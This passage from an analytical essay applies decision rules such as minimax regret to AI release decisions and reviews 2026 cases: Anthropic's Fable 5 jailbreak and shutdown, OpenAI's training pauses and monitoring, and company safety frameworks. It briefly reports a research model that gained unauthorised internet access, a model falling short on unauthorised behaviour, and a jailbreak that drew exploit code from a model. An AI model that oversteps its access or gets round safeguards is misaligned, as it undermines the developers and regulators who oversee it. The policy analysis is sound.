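where V is society's expected welfare in each period at the current belief μ and level l, and β, a number below 1, discounts later periods. The caps change as the regulator learns, and bad news can stop them from rising. They can also stay at zero for a time, so a temporary ban is a special case. In the example of publishing weights at the start of this section, the cap would be zero for the first year, and would then rise to full release or stay at zero depending on the news.

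**Theorem 1** states that this policy gives society the best guarantee. It achieves

max over policies of [ min over learning processes and firm preferences of E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μ, l*) ] ],

where l* is the level the firm chooses under the policy. The reasoning starts from the case in which the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator then cannot do better than to control the technology itself, which sets an upper limit on any guarantee. The rest of the proof shows that a better-informed firm never does worse for society than this. If it stays below the cap, it has either seen bad news or wants to be able to stop later if bad news arrives. Society suffers more from harm than the firm does, so it gains from this caution too.

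The proof assumes that the firm is more willing than society to take risks. A firm that feared lawsuits or bad publicity more than society feared the harm itself might release a beneficial system too slowly, and a cap would not speed it up.

Theorem 2 adds that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives this guarantee. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator can never, at any point, replace the rest of it with something that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A two-year freeze that applies regardless of the evidence is not time-consistent. If strong evidence of benefit arrived after a year, the regulator would want to lift the freeze, and firms that expected this would not take the commitment seriously. The adaptive limit includes the regulator's best response to news, so the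 regulator never has a reason to abandon it.

A policy can also fail the test because a firm changes its behavior to influence later rules, because the regulator learns that a danger it was guarding against is impossible, or because the regulator loses interest in enforcing a rule once the technology has spread.

Waiting can also give people time to reduce the harm, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, provided this is no easier at a larger scale. However, the assumption that the level never falls fits published weights and scientific knowledge better than hosted systems.

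They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The absence of significant harm is some evidence about the risk, but it does not show that a pause would have been unreasonable given what people knew in 2023.

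### The prior is still a problem

In both papers, the guarantee holds even for the worst way the firm might learn, but the firm and the regulator still start with the same known probability that the technology is beneficial. People who dispute whether a system would do more good than harm usually disagree about that probability.

The quota depends heavily on the probability of benefit, which was 0.5 in the example with a quota of 0.5. At a probability of 0.4, the regulator would set a quota of 0.25 and a charge of 3. At 0.8, it would allow full release and charge 44. If it did so and the correct probability was 0.4, a firm that knew this would refuse to pay, while a firm that shared the regulator's optimism would release fully, with an expected loss to society of 36 before counting the charge. A regulator could protect itself by using the lowest probability in its credence range, but if that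 range reached down to 0.25, it would allow no release, much as maximin does.

Adaptive minimax regret avoids this problem because it requires only limits on the gain and the loss. The pilot plan can also be used when people disagree about the probability of benefit, but unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's policies, it requires them to agree on the chance of detecting harm. If the probability of benefit could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and the chance of detection anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the pilot plan is worth between −33.6 and +48.8, so its sign is also unknown. Research on what a pilot can detect would narrow that range even if it did not show whether the system was beneficial.

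## The methods compared on one release decision

A developer is considering four policies for a hosted model that finds software flaws. It can withhold the model, limit it to vetted organisations, or release it to everyone. It can also start with vetted organisations and widen access in stages, pulling back if the number of confirmed intrusions passes a threshold. Its advisers can describe four futures but will not put probabilities on them.

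In the benign future, the model does more good than harm however many people use it. In the early-harm future, attackers misuse it while few people have access, so the developer can see the damage in time to respond. In the hidden-harm future, nothing goes wrong until almost everyone has the model, perhaps because software maintainers can keep up with the flaw reports until then but not afterwards. In the rival future, another company releases a similar model whatever the developer does.

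| Policy | Benign | Early harm | Hidden harm | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Limited release | 20 | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| Full release | 60 | −100 | −100 | 20 |
| Staged release | 50 | −10 | −90 | 10 |

The figures are invented. Withholding and full release have the same values as in the running example, except in the rival future, where attackers get a similar tool anyway and withholding only leaves defenders worse off. The staged plan gives up 10 of the benefit in the benign future because it starts slowly. Its trigger limits the loss to 10 if the harm shows early, but if the harm is hidden, the developer pulls back only after most of the damage is done.

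The best results in the four futures are 60, 0, 0 and 20, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Benign | Early harm | Hidden harm | Rival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 60 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| Limited release | 40 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Staged release | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

### What each method chooses

The minimax-regret choice is the limited release, with a largest regret of 40. The maximin choice is to withhold, because the worst result from withholding is −5 and the worst from the limited release is −10. That margin is small, and if the result of withholding in the rival future were −11 instead of −5, the maximin choice would also be the limited release.

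Suppose the advisers decide that the hidden-harm future is too far-fetched to consider. The staged plan's largest regret falls from 90 to 10, and it replaces the limited release as the minimax-regret choice. The staged plan also now dominates the limited release, because it is better in two of the three remaining futures and equal in the third. The developer should therefore discard the limited release before applying any rule. The maximin choice is still to withhold.

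| Method | All four futures | Without hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Withhold | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | Limited release | Staged release |
| Most futures with no loss | Withhold (3 of 4) | All tie (2 of 3) |
| Most futures with a regret of at most 15 | Limited and staged release tie (3 of 4) | Staged release (3 of 3) |
| Highest average, with equal weights | Limited release (2.5) | Staged release (16.7) |

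Across all four futures, a developer that wants to avoid a loss in as many futures as possible prefers to withhold. If it instead wants to keep regret to at most 15 in as many futures as possible, the limited release and the staged plan tie. With the limit lowered to 10, it prefers the staged plan. With the limit raised to 40, it prefers the limited release, which is the only policy that keeps regret within the limit in every future.

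Analysts do change such limits during a study. In the work on the imaginary river Waas, Kwakkel and colleagues lowered their limit on flood damage from €50 billion to €10 billion after the first round. They didn't use the stricter limit from the start mainly because it would have produced too many failures for their algorithm to describe clearly. That reason is sensible but unrelated to how much damage people would accept.

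The Hurwicz rule scores each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst results. The developer withholds if the weight on the best result is below 0.2, chooses the limited release if it is between 0.2 and about 0.69, and releases fully if it is higher. The developer never chooses the staged plan at any weight, even though it does well in two futures and loses little in a third. This is because its best result is lower than that of full release, and its worst is almost as bad.

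### Different questions

These answers conflict less than they seem to because the methods serve different purposes. Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing a policy from a finished table. Robustness analysis shows where a policy fails, and adaptive pathways add new policies to that table.

McPhail and colleagues give examples of when each measure suits a decision. If a city must not run out of water, its planners can count the futures in which supply covers demand. If they also worry about paying for a desalination plant that the city turns out not to need, regret is the better measure of that cost. A developer can separate its concerns in a similar way. If a law limits the harm a policy may cause, the developer could use regret to compare the policies that stay within the limit.

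*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* treats the standard methods as separate arguments in a policy debate, to be considered alongside arguments that are not about consequences. On this view, the fact that the limited release has the smallest maximum regret is a reason to choose it, but someone can accept that reason and still think another outweighs it.

Kwakkel and colleagues describe two ways to combine Robust Decision Making with pathways. Planners can find out where their policies fail and then build pathways to address those failures, or they can draw up the pathways first and then test them.

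A developer that tested the staged plan would find that it fails badly only in the hidden-harm future. The developer could then look for an earlier signal, such as the length of the maintainers' backlog at each stage. If watching the backlog kept the loss below 40, the staged plan would be the minimax-regret choice with all four futures included.

If there is no such signal, the developer could commit to stopping partway. Suppose it stops 30 per cent of the way from the limited release to the plan's widest stage, and all the effects change in proportion. The shortened plan is worth 29, −10, −30.5 and 6.5 in the four futures. Its largest regret is 31, so it replaces the limited release as the minimax-regret choice. Assuming proportional effects is pessimistic, because this harm is supposed to appear only with wide use.

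No rule for choosing would have produced either repair, because a rule only compares the policies it is given. A poor procedure for drawing up the list can also leave out the best compromises. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues) reports that most studies of water systems find the best plans for each future separately and then check how they perform in the others. In the release decision, full release is best in the benign and rival futures, and withholding is best in the other two. A list made this way would contain only those two policies and omit the limited release and the staged plan, because neither is best in any future. The minimax-regret choice would then be to withhold, with a largest regret of 60.

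The list of policies also affects which futures seem worth separating. Withholding is worth 0 whether the harm is early or hidden, and full release is worth −100 either way. A developer considering only those two policies would have no reason to distinguish early harm from hidden harm until someone proposed a plan that depends on seeing the harm in time. Helgeson describes analysts who, for this reason, divide up the futures again whenever the list of policies changes. He suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in setting up the table rather than choosing a policy from it.

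### Which futures to admit

In this example, including or excluding the hidden-harm future matters more than most of the choices between rules. Excluding it changes the minimax-regret choice, the choice by average and the result of both counts, and leaves only the maximin choice unchanged.

*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) recounts an airport-planning experiment with a similar result. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand for flights, and worse when the range was wide. In the release decision, however, the extra future counts against the adaptive plan. Airport planners can count passengers and respond as demand changes, but nothing warns the developer of a hidden harm. So a wider set of futures favours adaptive plans only if the planners would notice which future they were in.

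The same paper contains evidence that the choice of futures matters less. It tests 4,611 plans for limiting the pollution that a town releases into an imaginary lake, using 300 sets of futures picked in three ways. Changing the set often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10 per cent, but mostly left the plans' ranking unchanged. However, every set came from the same fixed ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.45 for the lake's natural rate of removing pollution. The result suggests that how futures are sampled from an agreed range has little effect on the ranking, but the developer's advisers disagree about the range itself.

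*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compares several sets of futures for a river system and finds that the ranking of water users by robustness depends on which set is used. Even analyses meant to be neutral between futures make assumptions about how far each uncertain factor can vary and whether the factors vary independently. For example, the 121 futures used earlier to test full release combined every repair rate with every level of harm from a rival's model, as if the two were independent. But a capable rival model would probably do more harm and also leave owners less time for repairs.

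There is no agreed test for which futures to include. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments should not rely on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. That is a reason to include several futures, but it doesn't show how to choose them. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a test because it defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", as quoted in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025). The advisers foresaw the hidden harm, since they listed it, but whether it is *reasonably* foreseeable seems to depend partly on how likely it is.

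### Whether this needs probabilities after all

The earlier objection, that leaving out a future amounts to giving it a probability of zero, applies here too. A developer that drops the hidden-harm future as too far-fetched has made an unstated judgement about its likelihood.

Counting futures is especially open to this objection, because the result depends on how finely the advisers divide them. Suppose they split the hidden-harm future into one where maintainers are overwhelmed and one where programmers can no longer check the model's work. If each policy has the same value in both, the limited release has regret of at most 15 in four of the five futures and the staged plan in three, which breaks the tie in favor of the limited release. If they split the benign future instead, the staged plan wins by the same margin.

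One reply is that a developer need only judge a future possible to include it in the analysis. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the set of states this way. This rule avoids probabilities in principle, but it is hard to apply because almost any future is possible in some sense. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which including a few extreme futures changed which plan was most robust and could make that plan costly or risky. A developer that included every possible future would be choosing its policy to suit the most extreme ones its advisers could imagine.

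A better reply is that the developer needs some judgement of likelihood, but not much. Helgeson gives the example of a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. The researchers wanted the reservoirs to meet demand with at least 95 per cent reliability, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing system fall short. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the climate was to be too dry or wet enough, instead of producing a detailed forecast that they could not defend.

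The developer can do something similar. Compared with the limited release, the staged plan is better by 30 in the benign future and by 5 in the rival future, worse by 85 in the hidden-harm future, and equal in the early-harm future. It therefore has the higher expected value if

30 × P(benign) + 5 × P(rival) > 85 × P(hidden harm).

This always holds if hidden harm is at most a third as likely as the benign future. Advisers' estimates could range from 30 to 70 per cent for the benign future and from 1 to 10 per cent for hidden harm, and they would all still prefer the staged plan to the limited release. They don't need to agree on the chance of early harm.

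The comparison settles only the choice between those two policies, and it relies on the values in the table. Grouping futures broadly also obscures differences among them. In a Californian water study that Helgeson describes, analysts identified a "Rapid Growth" group of futures in which the existing plan was supposed to fail, but the plan met its target in 39 per cent of that group's simulations. The column for hidden harm could be just as mixed. If it includes some cases in which the staged plan would lose 20 and others in which it would lose 500, the advisers would have to divide the column before relying on the comparison.

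This brings probabilities back, but in a form that is easier to dispute. If an adviser wants to leave out the hidden-harm future, others can ask whether it is less than a third as likely as the benign one, and why. With minimax regret alone, the adviser could change the choice by removing that future from the list, without answering that question.

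## Staged release in practice

None of the developers discussed here published a table of futures or named a decision rule, so their choices can only resemble the methods described so far. But they announced each step and usually gave reasons, so we can ask what they learned at one step and whether that knowledge could have changed the next.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the best-known early case. When the company published the largest of the model's four versions in November 2019, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This resembles an adaptive pathway, because OpenAI could have withheld the next version if it had seen signs of harm from the previous one. However, OpenAI could not recall the versions it had already published, and it did not fully control the schedule. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the largest version, so holding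 back OpenAI's version in November would have prevented little.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a different first step. On 7 April 2026, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to start repairing software before then.

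A developer following minimax regret would give the model to a random share of users. Anthropic instead chose organisations that many people depend on and that were unlikely to attack anyone. This is closer to the robustness example, where giving software maintainers a head start raised the share of machines repaired in time. Anthropic also had reason to wait before widening access, because it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model first.

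Outsiders soon had better evidence of what the model could do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Since the two models appeared at about the same time, the central estimates put Mythos Preview roughly four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5. Defenders therefore had only a few months before attackers might get something similar.

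It was harder to tell how much the model helped defenders. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded, and found 142 per cent more in April than the 2025 baseline and 262 per cent more in May. But spending on finding flaws rose sharply at the same time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

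These figures also leave out how quickly owners install the repairs. In the invented formula for full release, that speed largely determines whether a wider release does more good than harm.

Anthropic's stated condition for general release was that it had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, regardless of how the limited release went. The company had promised a public report on the project within 90 days, by early July, but it released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June, 63 days after the project began. Members' experience could have influenced that decision informally, but Anthropic had not named any result from the project that would have stopped the general release.

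### Fable 5 and the division by task

In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request concerned hacking, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards on hacking, was available only to members of Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

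So Anthropic divided the release by task as well as by user. To see why a developer might prefer this, suppose the classifiers in the running example reduce the benefit by a tenth.

| Policy | System is beneficial | System is harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to 37.5% without safeguards | +22.5 | −37.5 | 37.5 |
| Release to everyone, safeguards stop 95% of the harm | +54 | −5 | 6 |
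| Release to everyone, safeguards stop half of the harm | +54 | −50 | 50 |

If the safeguard classifiers work well, releasing the protected version to everyone is far better than releasing the unprotected one to only some users. The classifiers have to stop at least 62.5 per cent of the harm for the full release to match the partial one. So the dispute about whether release is good or bad becomes one about how well the classifiers work, which testers can at least study directly.

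Testers had tried extensively to get past the model's safeguards before the launch. Outsiders seeking rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. The model complied with none of an outside firm's harmful requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. However, the AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

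Attackers can spend far more than a thousand hours. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour test has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none, but a thousand attackers working 10 hours a week each would put in 10,000 hours every week. Anthropic wanted to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough for the company to notice and stop them, and did not claim that its safeguards were unbreakable. To help with this, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

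The safeguards were also broader than Anthropic wanted. It said they diverted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but caught some harmless requests. It said it would narrow the classifiers over time. This resembles an adaptive pathway that begins with strict limits and relaxes them as the developer learns.

### Three days later

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

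The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

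Officials could have had a reasonable argument for acting on weak evidence, because they could lift the ban later. In the running example, suppose the benefit of 60 builds up evenly over two years. The shutdown lasted 19 days, so it would lose about 1.6 of that benefit. It would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1.6 per cent chance of preventing a harm of 100. This calculation leaves out the disruption to people who rely on the model, but it shows why a short, reversible suspension needs much less evidence than a permanent ban.

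One can reply that this shutdown probably had almost no chance of preventing harm, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help elsewhere. The government seems to have asked whether the safeguards had failed, while Anthropic asked whether the failure gave attackers anything new. If Anthropic's comparison is right, its question is the better guide to harm. But a bypass that works for minor flaws might also work for serious ones, and checking this takes time.

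Anthropic also objected that the same standard would stop almost every new model, since nobody can build one that resists all jailbreaks. Even if one suspension seems to do little harm, suspending a model after every minor bypass would do a lot.

The shutdown also went further than the danger required. Even vetted organisations lost access to Mythos 5, although limiting access to them was the obvious step back from public release. The government restored it to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A developer that had prepared a partial restriction, such as sending every request about security to an older model, might have been able to offer officials a less drastic option.

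By July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Government testers had examined the safeguards and found them very strong. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks. According to the Commerce Secretary, the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). So the models came back after testing, repair and negotiation, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

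The company then started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. An agreed scale would have been more useful before 12 June, because a jailbreak's score could then have triggered a known response. By October, Anthropic had also replaced its single list of approved organisations with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

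### Permission without published conditions

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary system of advance approval, and cites the loss of Fable 5 as proof. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis likewise describes the result as licensing in practice.

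A government that controls the pace of release is a little like the regulator in the theory of speed limits, which caps a technology at each date and raises the cap as evidence arrives. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Without published conditions, developers cannot prepare the evidence officials want, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal stems from a safety risk or a political dispute. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

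### Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can withdraw

Officials could shut down Fable 5 because it ran on machines that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, so it had only 12 days to learn from the model's use before publishing them.

Moonshot took a precaution that it could not have added after release. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent.

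Suppose, very roughly, that the possible harm in the running example rises in proportion to the test score. Removing the material then cuts the harm from 100 to about 90, and the probability of benefit needed to justify publication falls from 0.625 to 0.60. If the score had stayed at the previous model's level, a probability of 0.38 would have been enough. The precaution helped, but its effect was small compared with the jump in ability since the previous model. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on the material Moonshot removed.

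Moonshot's decision to publish also affects other developers, because withholding a similar model now prevents less harm.

### OpenAI stops its own training

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped work on models before releasing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the August pause, which followed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

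Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test. This puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue, which is a sensible default when a short stop does little harm and continuing could do a lot, though a model could still do a lot in an hour.

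The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That condition didn't include a measurement, so nobody outside OpenAI could check on 1 October whether the company had met it. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but didn't meet the company's standard on unauthorised behaviour.

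On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

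OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On an adaptive pathway, a faster response lets planners set a trigger closer to the point of danger. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order, and noticing the problem and agreeing on what it means may take longer.

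These steps resemble waiting, as economists describe it, in one respect: a pause in training keeps later options open. OpenAI used the time to build safeguards. It did not pause mainly to learn whether its models would benefit the public, and the pause produced little evidence on that question.

### Harms that tests had missed

If staged release works as a pilot, limited use should reveal harms that laboratory tests missed. There is little evidence so far on whether it does. Epoch AI's reports from members of Project Glasswing cover flaws found and false alarms but not misuse, as one would expect from a group of defenders.

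The general release of Fable 5 exposed a gap in its safeguards, but not an actual harm. Company staff, governments and outside firms had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, yet the Amazon report still led to a new classifier within three weeks. On 12 June, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The model had been public for only three days by then, and the shutdown cut off further evidence from use.

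The more worrying failures happened earlier. The research model that gained internet access in September had not been publicly released, so monitoring that began only when customers got access would have missed the incident. A company that withholds a model usually keeps training, testing and using it, so withholding is not quite the risk-free policy it is in the running example. Internal use therefore needs its own triggers, as in the four-step pathway.

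In the PHP case, the damage depended on how quickly thousands of unrelated people installed a fix. No test of a single model would have shown that, and a small pilot probably wouldn't have either.

### Company frameworks as sets of triggers

The leading developers have written down some of their conditions in advance, in safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, finds that these policies share conditions for halting development, schedules for testing and some form of oversight. Companies revise the policies often, and the versions discussed below are from October 2024 (Anthropic), February 2025 (Google DeepMind) and April 2025 (OpenAI).

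| Company | What it measures | Who decides | If rivals lack similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether a model passes a threshold of dangerous capability | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | It may lower its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Whether a model reaches a critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | Its own use of the protocols may depend on theirs |
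| OpenAI | Whether a model reaches a High or Critical threshold | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group | It may adjust its requirements |

The triggers mainly concern what a model can do, because a company can test that before release. Harm also depends on who uses the model and how well others defend themselves, which capability tests don't measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also estimates how severe and how probable certain harms are, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. To calculate expected values from such estimates, a decision maker would also need comparable estimates of the benefits.

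OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's advice, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

One model has already reached the higher threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first to count as Critical for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold changed which safeguards OpenAI needed but did not stop the release. Ten days after the announcement, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026)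 reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Releasing a Critical model can be the right response if the safeguards work, but people may reasonably expect that rating to prevent a release.

None of the triggers in the table is based on the benefits lost by withholding a system. A company can be too cautious for a year, leaving software unrepaired or a disease untreated, without meeting any of them. The frameworks address only the regret from releasing a harmful system, while minimax regret also includes the regret from withholding a beneficial one.

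This matters less than it might, because companies earn money by releasing models and so have a strong reason to release whatever their frameworks allow. But revenue is a poor measure of public benefit. Volunteers who maintain important software may gain more from a model than a company that pays far more for it. Anthropic's donations and free use for defenders dealt with part of this problem, but no framework required them.

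### When a competitor moves first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule that lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) also reports OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" than the rival's.

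Several companies could each pass OpenAI's test in turn. If each adjustment raises the overall risk by 10 per cent, which the company making it might consider too little to matter, five in a row raise it by 61 per cent. A limit on the total increase would prevent this, but a company cannot enforce one on others.

A competitor can also be the first to slow down, which OpenAI's rule does not cover. OpenAI paused training in August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that its own safeguards prevent the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped altogether. According to Siddiqui, at a staff meeting in September OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement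 might be difficult. A company that pauses alone bears most of the burden, and its pause protects the public only to the extent that others do not build what it would have built.

Outside checks could make such promises easier to believe. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes four organisations, including METR, that evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside its offices. Their evaluations give rivals and regulators better evidence than the company's own claims, but OpenAI still decides what to release.

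### The European Union's sandboxes

In a sandbox under the European Union's AI Act, a developer and a public authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before it goes on the market, sometimes with real users. The authority supervises the work and can suspend it after finding a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce. Afterwards, the authority writes a report on the results, which the developer can use as evidence that the system complies with the law.

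The sandbox removes some of the legal risk of experimenting. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

Project Glasswing had some of the same features, such as a small group of users and a promise to report findings. But Anthropic chose the members, set the conditions and decided when to widen access. A European authority would have agreed the plan at the start and written its own report at the end, which would have made it harder to expand before anyone had assessed the first stage.

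The European arrangement is still weaker than the sandboxes in economic theory, where a regulator makes developers test a system before general release. Under the Act, developers choose whether to take part. Its sandboxes are also meant largely to help companies, especially small ones, bring products to market lawfully, and they do not limit the share of the population that gets a system afterwards.

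The Act has a separate rule for testing certain high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. Such tests can last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That condition suits a program that ranks job applicants, because an employer can reread rejected applications. It would be very hard to meet for a model that finds software flaws, because an attacker who has learned of a flaw could still use it after the developer withdraws the model.

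## Minimax regret in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train AI agents in simulations can rerun a situation as often as they like, unlike a developer releasing a model. Since 2020, some of them have used minimax regret to choose which situations an agent should practise on.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Its return is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with particular positions for the walls, the goal and the starting point. Agents trained on a narrow set of levels often fail on slightly different ones, so the choice of training levels is important.

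### Letting an algorithm choose the levels

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed automating the choice of training environments. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls. An algorithm then sets those features, and can take the agent's current behavior into account.

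Three ways of generating an agent's training levels match three old rules for making decisions without probabilities. Domain randomisation draws levels at random, which amounts to treating them all as equally likely. Building the levels where the agent scores worst corresponds to Wald's maximin, and building those where its regret is highest corresponds to Savage's minimax regret.

The first two methods work badly in mazes. Randomly placed blocks rarely form corridors, so the agent seldom has to find its way around anything. An adversary rewarded for the agent's low scores walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze that nobody could solve. Maximin had the same fault in the example of the rival's model. An adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by building an impossible maze, because the best possible agent would fail too, making the regret zero.

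### PAIRED step by step

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the return of the best possible policy on each level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), a method by Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret by comparing the agent that the developer wants to train, called the protagonist, with a second agent, called the antagonist. Each round has four steps.

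1. The adversary, a third learning system, builds a level. In the maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this gap as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three then update their policies.

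In some runs, the two agents received the ordinary maze reward instead, and learned to solve longer mazes that way. The adversary's reward was the gap in every run.

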